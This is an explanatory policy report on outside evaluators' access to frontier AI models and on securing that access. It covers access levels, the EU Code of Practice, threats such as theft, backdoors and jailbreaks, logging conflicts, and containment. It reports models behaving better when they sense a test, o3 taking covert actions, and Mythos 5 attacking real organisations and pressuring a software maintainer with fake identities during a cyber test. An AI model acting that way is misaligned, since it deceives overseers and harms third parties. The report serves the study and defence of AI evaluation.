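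Access, information and time affect one another. A tester with three days will not get through hundreds of pages of internal reports. Access to log-probabilities can partly make up for a short testing period, because the tester needs fewer samples. But more of one does not always make up for less of another. Even a tester with complete knowledge of the training data would find it hard to detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, from outputs alone.

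### The proposed access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels, called AL1, AL2 and AL3. Each level includes everything in the one below it.

| | AL1 | Added at AL2 | Added at AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Outputs, chain of thought, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, classifiers on or off | Unfiltered fine-tuning, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Full activations, gradients and logits; custom training objectives; full access to classifiers |
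| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, assertions about internal tests, description and performance of safeguards | Sampling settings, non-public tool configurations, detailed test methods | Dataset contents, agent design, full test reports, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Jumps in capability where release depends on the result |
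| Proposed match in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

The labels are useful shorthand, but some of their definitions are inconsistent. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as offering minimal information, yet it includes the design of the filters, which they elsewhere class as substantial disclosure. They also count reading activations as grey-box access but leave it out of their list for AL2, the grey-box level. Anyone negotiating access should therefore name the specific items as well as the level. Companies can also mix levels, for example by offering AL2 model access with AL1 information.

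### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose advanced general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", for example by helping with chemical weapons or escaping human control. Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to comply. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, available online from the Future of Life Institute, commits signatories to giving qualified outside evaluators "adequate" access, information, time and other resources.

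Adequate access includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits (the raw scores behind log-probabilities) and chains of thought. It also includes the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". A company that has never made a helpful-only model has no clear duty to make one, but would still be expected to share its least restricted version.

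The Code mentions 20 business days only as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues sometimes call this a requirement, which is too strong. Still, a signatory that allowed only a week would need a good explanation.

One of the two exceptions to outside evaluation is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which must have either completed the Code's full risk assessment or been on the market before the chapter came out. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially raise the risk. It must also have no known differences that would materially raise the risk. The company makes this comparison itself but has to justify it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

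The other exception applies when a company searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but still fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The company must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. How broad this exception is depends on who counts as qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an AI Office workshop on that question.

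The terms for models already on the market are more specific. Under Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its chains of thought and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The measure does not list activations, and the exception for similarly safe models also applies. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should probably get the same versions before release, since the security risks and costs are similar. That seems right, although a leak before release would also expose an unannounced product.

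Signatories must also report to the AI Office what access and resources they gave their own testers and outside testers. The Office can then see when a company let its own testers examine the model's activations but gave outside testers only a chat window.

The proposed match between the access levels and the Code may make AL1 look sufficient more often than it is. In the Code's glossary, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. But the recitals state that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code separately requires state-of-the-art evaluations. If AL2 is the state of the art, evaluators should normally get it for a major new model. Charnock and colleagues caution that meeting one of these standards does not guarantee compliance.

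The glossary's definition of best practice is also circular, because it depends on what the developers accept among themselves. If they all gave outsiders very little, the standard would stay low. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) makes a similar but broader complaint, that the Office's enforcement relies on definitions that companies have partly set.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Through the AI Office it can demand documents (Article 91), run its own evaluations (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93). It can also issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that it can cut a company off from the EU market.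 For models that were already available, enforcement starts only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. A company that has not signed the Code must still comply with the Act but can argue for a different way of doing so.

The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. The requests covered independent external evaluations, among other topics, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the safety requests went to about ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports. She added that the Commission had sent the companies guidelines for carrying out an external evaluation. The guidelines could do more than the Code to settle what "adequate" means.

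### The case for white-box access

Charnock and colleagues, who include Stephen Casper, draw much of their general argument from a 2024 paper by Casper and others. Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts that users might type, so testing outputs alone is an unreliable way to find jailbreaks and backdoors. Evaluators with white-box access, who can inspect and alter a model's internals, have more ways to search for them. The best evidence for this comes from open-weight models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box access to a closed model.

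A more urgent reason is that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on how often OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions. When researchers removed reasoning in which the model suspected a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a second comparison, inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who assumed that o3 behaved the same way outside tests could have seriously underestimated how often it took covert actions.

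This experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access does not allow, but it did not require activations. The argument for providing activations is that a model may recognise a test without writing that it does. When Anthropic examined its Mythos Preview model with probes and a tool that translates activations into words, it found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. A newer technique gave an unspoken rate of 16%. The unspoken rates depend on how well the tools read the activations, and nobody has an independent record of what a model "noticed" to check them against.

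Anthropic also suppressed the internal patterns linked to test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found that some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. This is better evidence than a probe score alone because the intervention changed what the models did. Some doubt remains, because suppressing those patterns could have had other effects on the models.

Apollo wants outside evaluators to receive, at minimum, raw chains of thought, fine-tuning access, versions with reduced safeguards, the relevant tools and activations. If a company can suppress a model's test awareness internally, Apollo thinks outsiders should get an equivalent control. It also proposes that evaluators receive any access the company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show they do not need it. Apollo treats access to activations as part of the state of the art, whereas Charnock and colleagues place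 it at AL3, which they consider beyond the state of the art. Apollo would benefit from the access it proposes, but much of its evidence comes from the developers' own experiments.

Apollo goes too far in asking evaluators to assume that test awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. A model that solves a hard cyber task has demonstrated the ability whether or not it recognised the test. Awareness matters much more for tests of behaviour, and for low scores on capability tests when the model had a reason to underperform. Evaluators should press hardest for access to the model's activations in those cases.

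Companies can object over security, intellectual property and cost. Deeper access gives an evaluator more material for reverse engineering. Even log-probabilities can reveal something about a model's size and architecture, and in some settings researchers have used deeper access to recover parts of a model's weights. Detailed training information could help a competitor, especially if the same evaluator works for several companies. Setting up the controls also takes skilled staff, often during the busiest weeks before a release.

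Developers can allow many useful white-box tests without handing over the weights. They can run an approved probe and return the scores, or provide an interface with a control that suppresses the model's awareness of being tested. In this arrangement, called structured access, the evaluator runs approved operations while the model stays on the developer's servers. This makes the model harder to steal, although someone who makes enough queries may still learn about its architecture. Cryptographic methods could protect more, but Charnock and colleagues think they need to become more efficient and easier to use before companies can rely on them at scale.

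The effort required is a better reason not to build a new interface for one small test than to refuse all access to activations. A company that already runs probes on its own models has done much of the work needed to provide that access. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated contact person and shared standards to shorten negotiations, and they consider AL2 clearly feasible for the leading companies. A trial on one closed model would reveal more about whether AL3 is feasible than further argument would.

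### What developers have given

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a comparison of outside testing at eight developers, based partly on a survey of companies. It covers only one model from each developer, and much of it is self-reported.

| Developer and model | Deepest access reported | Longest continuous access before release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 |
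| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary model with filters off | More than 3 weeks, up to 5 |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | More than 5 weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pre-release snapshots | Not stated |

The Institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. None of the other developers reported giving outsiders activations or gradients. The survey grouped helpful-only and base models together, although testing a base model can make an ability look weaker than it is.

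xAI reported the longest access, but did not name its evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask them what they received. Its answer also conflicts with Charnock and colleagues' impression that no leading company had given evaluators more than 20 business days. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Charnock and colleagues put the access given to Apollo and UK AISI at less than a week in one place and one week in another. Either is at most a quarter of the Code's example.

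In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, OpenAI gave good access to the model but limited access to information. Charnock and colleagues cite the evaluation as part of a recent improvement, with more time and with access to chains of thought. However, OpenAI only attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal test results, which METR could not check without seeing those results.

An attestation is still worth having because it takes little effort to provide and commits the company to a specific statement that could embarrass it later. It would be more useful if the company specified which internal tests and model version it covered, and what would have counted as a contradiction. Otherwise, a company could truthfully report no contradiction because it had never run a comparable test.

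### A worked request

Suppose a developer claims that its unreleased model cannot take over a simulated company network without human help, and therefore plans to release it without extra cyber controls. The threshold is success in 5% of runs. A pilot on the ordinary model produced many refusals, so the evaluator needs a version without safeguards. A reasonable request might look like this.

| Item | Question it answers | Fallback |
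|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version, classifiers off, with raw chain of thought | Can the model do the task, and did it fail, refuse or hold back? | Ordinary model with classifiers off, and a count of refusals |
| Release candidate, for harmless tasks only | Is the helpful-only version about as capable? | The developer's scores for both versions on the same tasks |
| Fine-tuning on solutions to similar tasks | Does brief training uncover an ability the model did not show? | The developer trains on the evaluator's data and returns the model's answers |
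| Probe scores, or a control that suppresses test awareness | Did the model treat the network as a test, and does its score change if it doesn't? | The developer runs the check on the evaluator's transcripts |
| System prompt, tools and sampling settings | Is the set-up as strong as a capable attacker's? | The evaluator's own set-up, compared with the developer's on a few tasks |
| Cyber material excluded from training | Is a low score plausible? | A yes or no answer for each main topic |
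| Methods and results of the developer's own cyber tests | Do inside and outside results agree, and if not, why? | A signed attestation naming the tests it covers |
| Computing budget and rate limits for at least 60 full runs | Could the true success rate still be above the threshold? | Fewer runs, with a wider stated range |
| 20 business days with a frozen version | Is there time to fix faults and repeat failed runs? | A shorter test that reports which checks the evaluator skipped |

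The threshold is the reason for using 60 runs. If the model fails all 60, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its success rate in that set-up is below about 5%. With only 20 runs, all failures, the rate could still be as high as 14%. In either case the evaluator would have to read the transcripts, because a broken tool could also make every run fail.

Over the 20 days, the evaluator might spend the first five debugging the network and tools, the next ten on the main runs, and the last five on fine-tuning and repeats. If the developer offers only ten days, the evaluator should probably still do the debugging and main runs but have the developer do the fine-tuning.

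The request leaves out the weights, gradients, classifier thresholds and full training data because none of them would help much with this claim. It also leaves out log-probabilities. Taking over a network involves thousands of tokens and many possible routes, so evaluators could learn little about the chance of success from the probability of any one sequence.

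## Protecting access against theft, leaks and misuse

Once a developer agrees to a request like that one, outsiders can use its model to get help with a cyberattack, possibly from their own offices and laptops. The RUSI paper by Hurel and colleagues gives the most detailed public account of what could go wrong. The taskforce behind it held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including staff of AI companies, evaluators and cybersecurity specialists. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project.

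### What can go wrong

Hurel and colleagues sort the threats into seven categories. Model theft means getting a working copy of a model, either by taking its weights or by distillation, which is training another model on its answers to a very large number of questions. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how a company trained its model to build a similar one. Model manipulation means changing the model, for instance by planting a backdoor. A jailbreak or other safety bypass gets around the protections without changing the model.

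The other categories are familiar from computer security. Accidental exposure covers mistakes such as a misconfigured storage folder. Credential compromise is the theft of passwords or access keys, and access persistence is access that continues after the agreed period. The taskforce treats weaponisation, which means using a model to cause real harm, as an outcome of the other threats.

Jailbreaks differ from the other items on this list because developers often ask evaluators to find them. The danger is that a working jailbreak leaks before the developer fixes it.

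The taskforce then rated how far each kind of access contributes to each threat. A dash means that it gave no rating.

| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals (read) | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
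| Internals (write) | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

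"High" means the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access clearly helps, and "Low" means it helps only indirectly. The ratings don't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. For example, leaked test results and a model retrained to assist attackers are both rated "High" somewhere in the table, though hardly anyone would consider them equally bad.

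Write access to a model's internals is the most dangerous kind. A jailbreak lasts only until the session ends, but a change to the weights affects everyone who uses the model afterwards. The developer can avoid much of this danger by giving the evaluator a separate copy to retrain and deleting it at the end, so that a planted backdoor never reaches a customer. While the copy exists, it needs the same protection as a helpful-only model.

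Hurel and colleagues rate stolen credentials at least "Medium" for seven of the eight kinds of access. A thief with an evaluator's password gets whatever access the evaluator had, whether to a chat window or to the model's activations. An account left open after the test gives an intruder the same opportunity, and by then nobody may be watching it. Hurel and colleagues write that both problems amplify threats across every type of access, but in the row for reading internals, their matrix has no rating for access left open. This is hard to understand, because someone whose read access never ended could keep copying.

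In April 2026, a group of outsiders used Anthropic's restricted Mythos model without authorization, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*, which relies on a Bloomberg report. One person involved had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation work at a third-party company. The group guessed the model's online location from its knowledge of Anthropic's other models and from details leaked in a breach at Mercor, a recruitment start-up. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond a vendor's environment.

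### Limits of the matrix

The ratings are expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, partly because companies disclose few incidents. They also describe model outputs and evaluation data as the lowest risks overall, although both have a "High" rating in the matrix and configuration is the only row without one.

More seriously, no row in the taskforce's table covers helpful-only models. Querying one would fall under "Model outputs", where the taskforce rates weaponisation only "Medium". By its own definition the rating should be "High" for these models, because an attacker without this access would first have to get past the safeguards. The rating for stolen credentials should go up for the same reason. Safety bypass matters less because helpful-only models have few safeguards to bypass.

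The matrix covers human wrongdoing and error. Hurel and colleagues mention models that misbehave on their own but set that problem aside, so the matrix does not cover the risk of an agent escaping from its test environment. They also exclude access by government regulators and law enforcement.

A developer also needs to consider who might attack. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) places threats to remote evaluations on two five-point scales, one for the attacker's resources and one for how much deliberate intent the threat requires. The threats range from an access key that someone posts publicly by mistake, which is at the bottom of both scales because anyone who finds it can use it, to working out a model's secrets from a chip's power consumption, which is at the top of both. A disgruntled contractor needs strong motivation but few resources.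 An evaluator with a small security budget should start with the threats that require few resources and little intent.

### Matching controls to threats

Hurel and colleagues propose the controls below, among others, and assign each of them to the developer or to both sides.

| Control | Main threat | What it stops | What it leaves | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Weaponisation, theft | People with a known history or a conflict of interest | People with clean records who later come under pressure | Both |
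| Hardware security keys | Stolen credentials | Logins with a stolen password | Theft of a session that is already open | Developer |
| Least privilege | Stolen credentials | One account opening every model | Misuse of whatever the account does allow | Developer |
| Expiring accounts | Access left open | Use after the end date | Earlier misuse, and copies already made | Developer |
| Scoped interface | Reconstruction | Operations that the test does not need | Misuse of the permitted operations | Developer |
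| Query review | Reconstruction | Unusual volumes and patterns | Slow misuse that resembles the test | Developer |
| Rules for storing transcripts | Theft | Stray copies on laptops and in email | Deliberate copying | Both |
| No-export environment | Theft | Bulk downloads | Photographs, notes and memory | Developer |
| Breach notice | Accidental exposure, stolen credentials | Long delays before anyone closes an account | The first hours, and breaches that nobody notices | Both |

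The list of controls assigns every technical control to the developer and none to the evaluator alone. This is an odd fit for transcripts, which are usually stored on the evaluator's computers. When both sides share a duty, each may assume the other is doing it, so the agreement should name one person responsible for each duty. The list also has no entry for model manipulation, the threat that makes write access so risky. The closest control is sandboxed fine-tuning, which is listed under jailbreaks and would provide much of the needed protection.

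A hardware key is a small device that must be present at login and responds only to the genuine site, so a fake login page collects nothing useful. But after login, the server issues a token, a string of characters that keeps the user signed in, and a thief who copies it may not need the key. Hurel and colleagues cite an attack reported in August 2025, in which thieves stole tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and extracted large amounts of data. Tokens for a helpful-only model should expire within about an hour and work only on the evaluator's device.

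Least privilege, the rule that an account can do only what its owner's task requires, might have stopped the Mythos group. A server that checks a user's permission for each model separately would refuse someone who had only guessed a model's address. Query review would probably have helped less, because a reviewer searching for dangerous prompts would have found none. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the group asked Mythos only for simple things such as websites, to keep Anthropic from noticing.

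Reviewers monitoring a helpful-only model can get too many misuse alerts, because the authorised work consists largely of dangerous prompts. If 95% of an evaluator's 5,000 prompts set off an alarm, the developer gets 4,750 alerts, and reviewers could easily miss a thief's prompts among them. Reviewers should instead compare each account's activity with the agreed test plan, including its subject, its volume, and the evaluator's usual hours and network.

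Some evaluators work close to the weights, for example when they fine-tune a model or study its activations. A no-export environment lets them run calculations but blocks downloads. Tlaie and Farrell also recommend limiting bandwidth. If the weights take up 1 terabyte, a thief would need about 93 days to copy them over a connection limited to 1 megabit per second, more than three times the length of a four-week evaluation. The same connection could carry about 300 gigabytes in four weeks, which is ample for results that are mostly text. Bandwidth limits do almost nothing to prevent misuse, though, because even this connection could carry a page of instructions for making a weapon in well under a second.

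Transcripts from a helpful-only model are themselves hazardous. They may contain the model's best answers to the most dangerous questions the evaluators could think of, already sorted and graded. Someone could also use them to train another model to comply with harmful requests. Evaluators should store them encrypted in one place and keep them out of email, shared notebooks and ordinary backups. Automated grading needs the same care, because a grader that runs on another company's model sends that company every transcript it grades.

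Reporting a breach quickly matters more than reporting it completely. If an evaluator loses a laptop on Friday evening and reports it on Monday morning, a thief has had about 60 hours to use it. Both sides need a telephone number they can call at any hour to have an account closed, without waiting to work out what happened.

### Where the access takes place

The place where the evaluator works determines which of these controls are available.

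| Place | Protection for the model | Protection for the test questions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote interface to the developer's servers | Good for the weights, but a stolen account may work from anywhere | Weak, because the developer can record everything | Building an interface for each deeper operation |
| Trusted execution environment | Strong if the hardware holds up | Potentially strong | Complicated setup and little experience with large models |
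| Developer's premises | Strong, with supervision in person | Weak on the developer's machines | Travel, screening and less freedom to use the evaluator's own tools |
| Weights on the evaluator's computers | Only as good as the evaluator's security | Strong | Expensive computers and security staff |

Structured access through a remote interface can give evaluators what Tlaie and Farrell call "de facto white-box" access, which lets them run any process on a model without being able to copy its weights. The developer then has to make sure that no permitted process returns the weights piece by piece, which gets harder as the interface becomes more flexible.

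Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation for security, but they consider it unfeasible as a general arrangement at present. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and governments may suspect foreign inspectors of espionage. That objection is much stronger against compulsory cross-border inspections than against voluntary visits by an evaluator the developer has chosen, and Tlaie and Farrell recommend voluntary visits for now. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use, such as document review rooms, escorts and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices. Making the model reachable only from one room also prevents anyone from using a stolen password elsewhere.

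A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is an area of a computer's hardware that shields data while the computer is processing it, even from the people who run the machine. The chip can also issue a signed statement identifying the program running inside. In principle, an evaluator could check before sending any questions that the program keeps no logs, and the developer could keep its weights hidden from the evaluator.

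Handing over the weights gives an evaluator the most freedom and privacy, but the developer loses control of the copy. In February 2023 Meta distributed its language model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues classify the leak as accidental exposure and attribute it to human and technical errors together with inadequate protection, although someone presumably uploaded the files deliberately. Meta could not undo the leak by closing an account, because anyone with the files could run the model without Meta's servers.

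The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If each of 100 recipients independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. A single leak of a helpful-only model would let the public use it without first having to remove refusals. A developer should probably hand over such weights only if the evaluator can't answer its question through remote or on-site testing and can protect the weights about as well as the developer does.

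### The cost of privacy-preserving tools

Several techniques could let two parties work together without seeing each other's secrets. Tlaie and Farrell consider trusted execution environments the most promising, but in 2025 they did not know whether these could handle models with billions of parameters. An early demonstration ran only benchmark tests and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues add that secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, which is awkward for tests that run overnight. State-level attackers may also be able to infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use.

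Homomorphic encryption would let a computer run calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it, but Tlaie and Farrell judge it far from ready for modern language models. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result while each keeps its own data hidden. Tlaie and Farrell give the example of a group of companies checking their combined training data for bias, which is very different from questioning a helpful-only model for four weeks.

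A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its model passed a test without revealing the model. Researchers have proposed ways to do this for machine learning, but it is unclear whether they will work for the largest models. The proof would confirm only that the calculation was correct, so the evaluator would still have to judge whether the test was any good.

Differential privacy adds random noise to a published result so that nobody can work out the contribution of any single item, but the noise makes the result less accurate. The standard method for a count uses noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. On a 100-question test, ε = 1 shifts the score by roughly 1.4 points, which is tolerable, while ε = 0.1 shifts it by about 14 points. With a shift that large, a true score of 45% could easily come out above a 50% decision threshold.

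None of these tools would stop an authorised user from asking the model for help with an attack. A secure enclave would shield a thief's conversation as well as an evaluator's, making misuse harder for the developer to notice.

A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, takes few resources by comparison. If the developer records the hash of the weights before the test, the evaluator can later compare it with the hash of the file the server is running. This check relies on the server reporting its hash correctly, but it would at least expose an accidental change of version.

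### The conflict over logs

Developers want to record what evaluators do with a dangerous model, and evaluators want to keep their test questions secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this kind of conflict a mutual privacy problem, which exists when the model's owner and the evaluator each require some information that the other wants to keep private.

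For example, the model's owner may want to protect the weights while evaluators need access to them. With logs, the owner needs assurance that evaluators are staying within the agreed limits. It does not need the test questions themselves, but the simplest way to get that assurance is to read the prompts, which contain the questions.

Evaluators have good reasons to keep their test questions secret. If the questions get into a model's training data, even by accident, later scores will overstate what the model can do. Leaking questions about national security may also be dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected official emissions tests and changed their behaviour. A dishonest AI developer would not need detection software, because it knows which accounts belong to the evaluators. Bucknall and colleagues also point out that the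 designers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

Developers can reply that secrecy makes evaluations worse. After an early outside audit, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but suggest giving evaluators more information about the model instead. That would address most of Anthropic's concern, but it would not help a developer detect misuse of a helpful-only model.

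Zero data retention, which OpenAI offered to some of its GPT-5 testers, is the most familiar compromise. Bucknall and colleagues object that an evaluator may have no way to verify that the developer keeps to it. Evaluators can plant a few questions about invented facts and check whether later models know the answers, but this would only reveal whether the developer trained on the questions, not whether its staff read them. Zero data retention also leaves the developer without a transcript to trace the source if a dangerous answer later turns up on the internet.

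In September 2026 Anthropic announced a different arrangement for business customers. Companies had complained that its data retention requirement kept them from using its best models with sensitive information, and Anthropic dropped the requirement, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, which stores the data for misuse detection in cloud storage that the customer controls. The customer holds the encryption keys and receives the alerts, and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. A month earlier OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, which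 is meant to monitor for safety without retaining prompts and outputs.

Both systems are for customers, but evaluators could use something similar. How well it would work depends on who is misusing the model. If one of the evaluator's employees is asking the model for things outside the test, or an outsider has stolen a password, an alert to the evaluator's security lead should reach someone willing to act. If the security lead is the culprit, or an intruder controls the evaluator's storage, the alert goes to the wrong person and the logs may disappear.

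Hashes can make logs held by the evaluator harder to falsify. The developer's server calculates a hash of each exchange, keeps the hash and discards the text. In a dispute, the evaluator gives the developer the relevant part of the log, and the developer checks it against the hashes. The developer can then detect any edited or missing exchange, but may not be able to recover its contents. Each prompt should include a random string so that nobody can guess a question and use the hashes to confirm it. The evaluator still has to trust the server to discard the text.

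The developer can also keep metadata, such as the account, time, network and length of each request, without keeping any content. These records could reveal an unfamiliar device or a sudden rise in volume, but not an authorised evaluator who asks a few extra questions during working hours.

Bucknall and colleagues also propose a neutral intermediary who sees the whole evaluation and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and the two sides would have to find someone they both trust. Attackers would also have one more place to steal transcripts from. Showing the intermediary only the disputed log entries would reduce that risk.

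Evaluators can also limit how many of their test questions they expose at once. With 200 comparable questions, they could use 100 now and save the rest for the next model. If that model does much better on the old questions than on the new ones, the old ones have probably leaked into training. With 100 questions in each set and scores around 50%, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 14 points, so evaluators would notice only a fairly large leak. Test questions are also expensive to write, especially in specialised subjects.

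For most tests, the best available arrangement is probably for the developer to keep metadata and hashes while the evaluator keeps the text in storage that its testers can't alter. The developer sees less than it would with full logs but can still investigate a specific suspicion. When the questions aren't secret, full logging by the developer is simpler and safer.

### A worked access plan

Suppose five evaluators from one organisation will test a helpful-only model on 300 biology questions, 60 of them secret, over four weeks (20 working days). The model has no tools or internet connection, so the plan covers only people and data. The evaluators will ask each question ten times, for 3,000 requests, and both sides agree to allow another 2,000 for debugging and repeats. The total of 5,000 averages 50 requests per person per day.

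| When | What happens | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | The two sides vet the five evaluators. The developer assesses the evaluator's security. Each side names a security lead who has no account on the model. | A signed list of names, permissions and end dates |
| One week before | The developer issues five personal accounts with hardware keys. The team rehearses on the ordinary model, including a report of a lost key. | The time from the report to the closed account |
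| Days 1–17 | The team debugs the test and runs the 240 questions that are not secret. The developer keeps full logs and compares them with the test plan. | Weekly totals for each account, which both leads check |
| Days 18–20 | The team runs the 60 secret questions. The evaluator stores the text, and the developer keeps hashes and metadata. | Matching counts of requests on both sides |
| Evening of day 20 | All five accounts expire. The developer cancels open tokens and shuts down the model's online address. | A list of every account, key and token that could reach the model, with its status |
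| Next working day | All five evaluators try to log in, and then try an old token. They return their hardware keys. | Records of the failed attempts from both sides |
| 30 days later | The developer searches its server records for any later request that succeeded. The evaluator checks its storage for stray transcripts. | A signed report from each security lead |

Every account reaches only this model, only from the evaluator's managed laptops, and only during a ten-hour window on working days. Over 28 days, five accounts that worked around the clock would give a thief 3,360 account-hours to exploit, and the ten-hour window reduces that to 1,000. If the developer then forgot to close the unrestricted accounts for another 90 days, the thief would have 10,800 more.

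If an account makes more than 100 requests in a day, the developer's security lead calls the evaluator's security lead. This limit would stop someone from distilling the model quickly, but not a thief who needs only one request, so the device and network checks matter more. If a request comes from an unknown device, the developer closes the account before investigating.

The transcripts stay in encrypted storage, where the five evaluators can read and add files but not delete or download them. Confidentiality clauses can set out what the evaluator may publish. After the test, the evaluator can move any transcripts it needs as evidence for its findings to an archive that opens only when both security leads use their keys, and delete the rest. A certificate of deletion is worth having, but it can't rule out copies made earlier.

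The developer's final check should extend beyond the five named accounts, because test teams often create extra access keys for grading scripts or shared tools, and these may have no expiry date. The developer should start from the model and list everything with permission to reach it, and the evaluator should compare that list with its own record of the keys it created. Failed logins prove only that those credentials no longer work. Shutting down the model's address as well cuts off any key that both sides have forgotten.

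## Keeping the tested model inside its environment

The model in that biology test could only answer questions. In a cyber evaluation, the model gets a computer, hacking tools and an instruction to break into something. The developer has usually switched off the classifiers too, so if someone leaves a connection open by mistake, no filter will stop the model from using it to attack a stranger's server.

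The remaining safeguard is the model's own training, which failed several times in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. These models ran with classifiers off but, unlike helpful-only models, still had their safety training. Such training helps less in a cyber test than elsewhere, because the evaluator wants the model to attack and the model has to work out which systems it may target. A helpful-only model needs at least as much containment as these models did.

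Cyber tests also encourage this behaviour. They select for persistence and for creativity in getting round obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The evaluation company Irregular reports in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its own cases occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an evaluator who runs 5,000 simulations has about a 39% chance of at least one incident.

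### Open internet access at UK AISI

UK AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It had also disabled the classifiers. From 25 July 2026 it ran a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It tested seven models in 122 runs.

Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that only human vigilance had prevented it in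 several cases.

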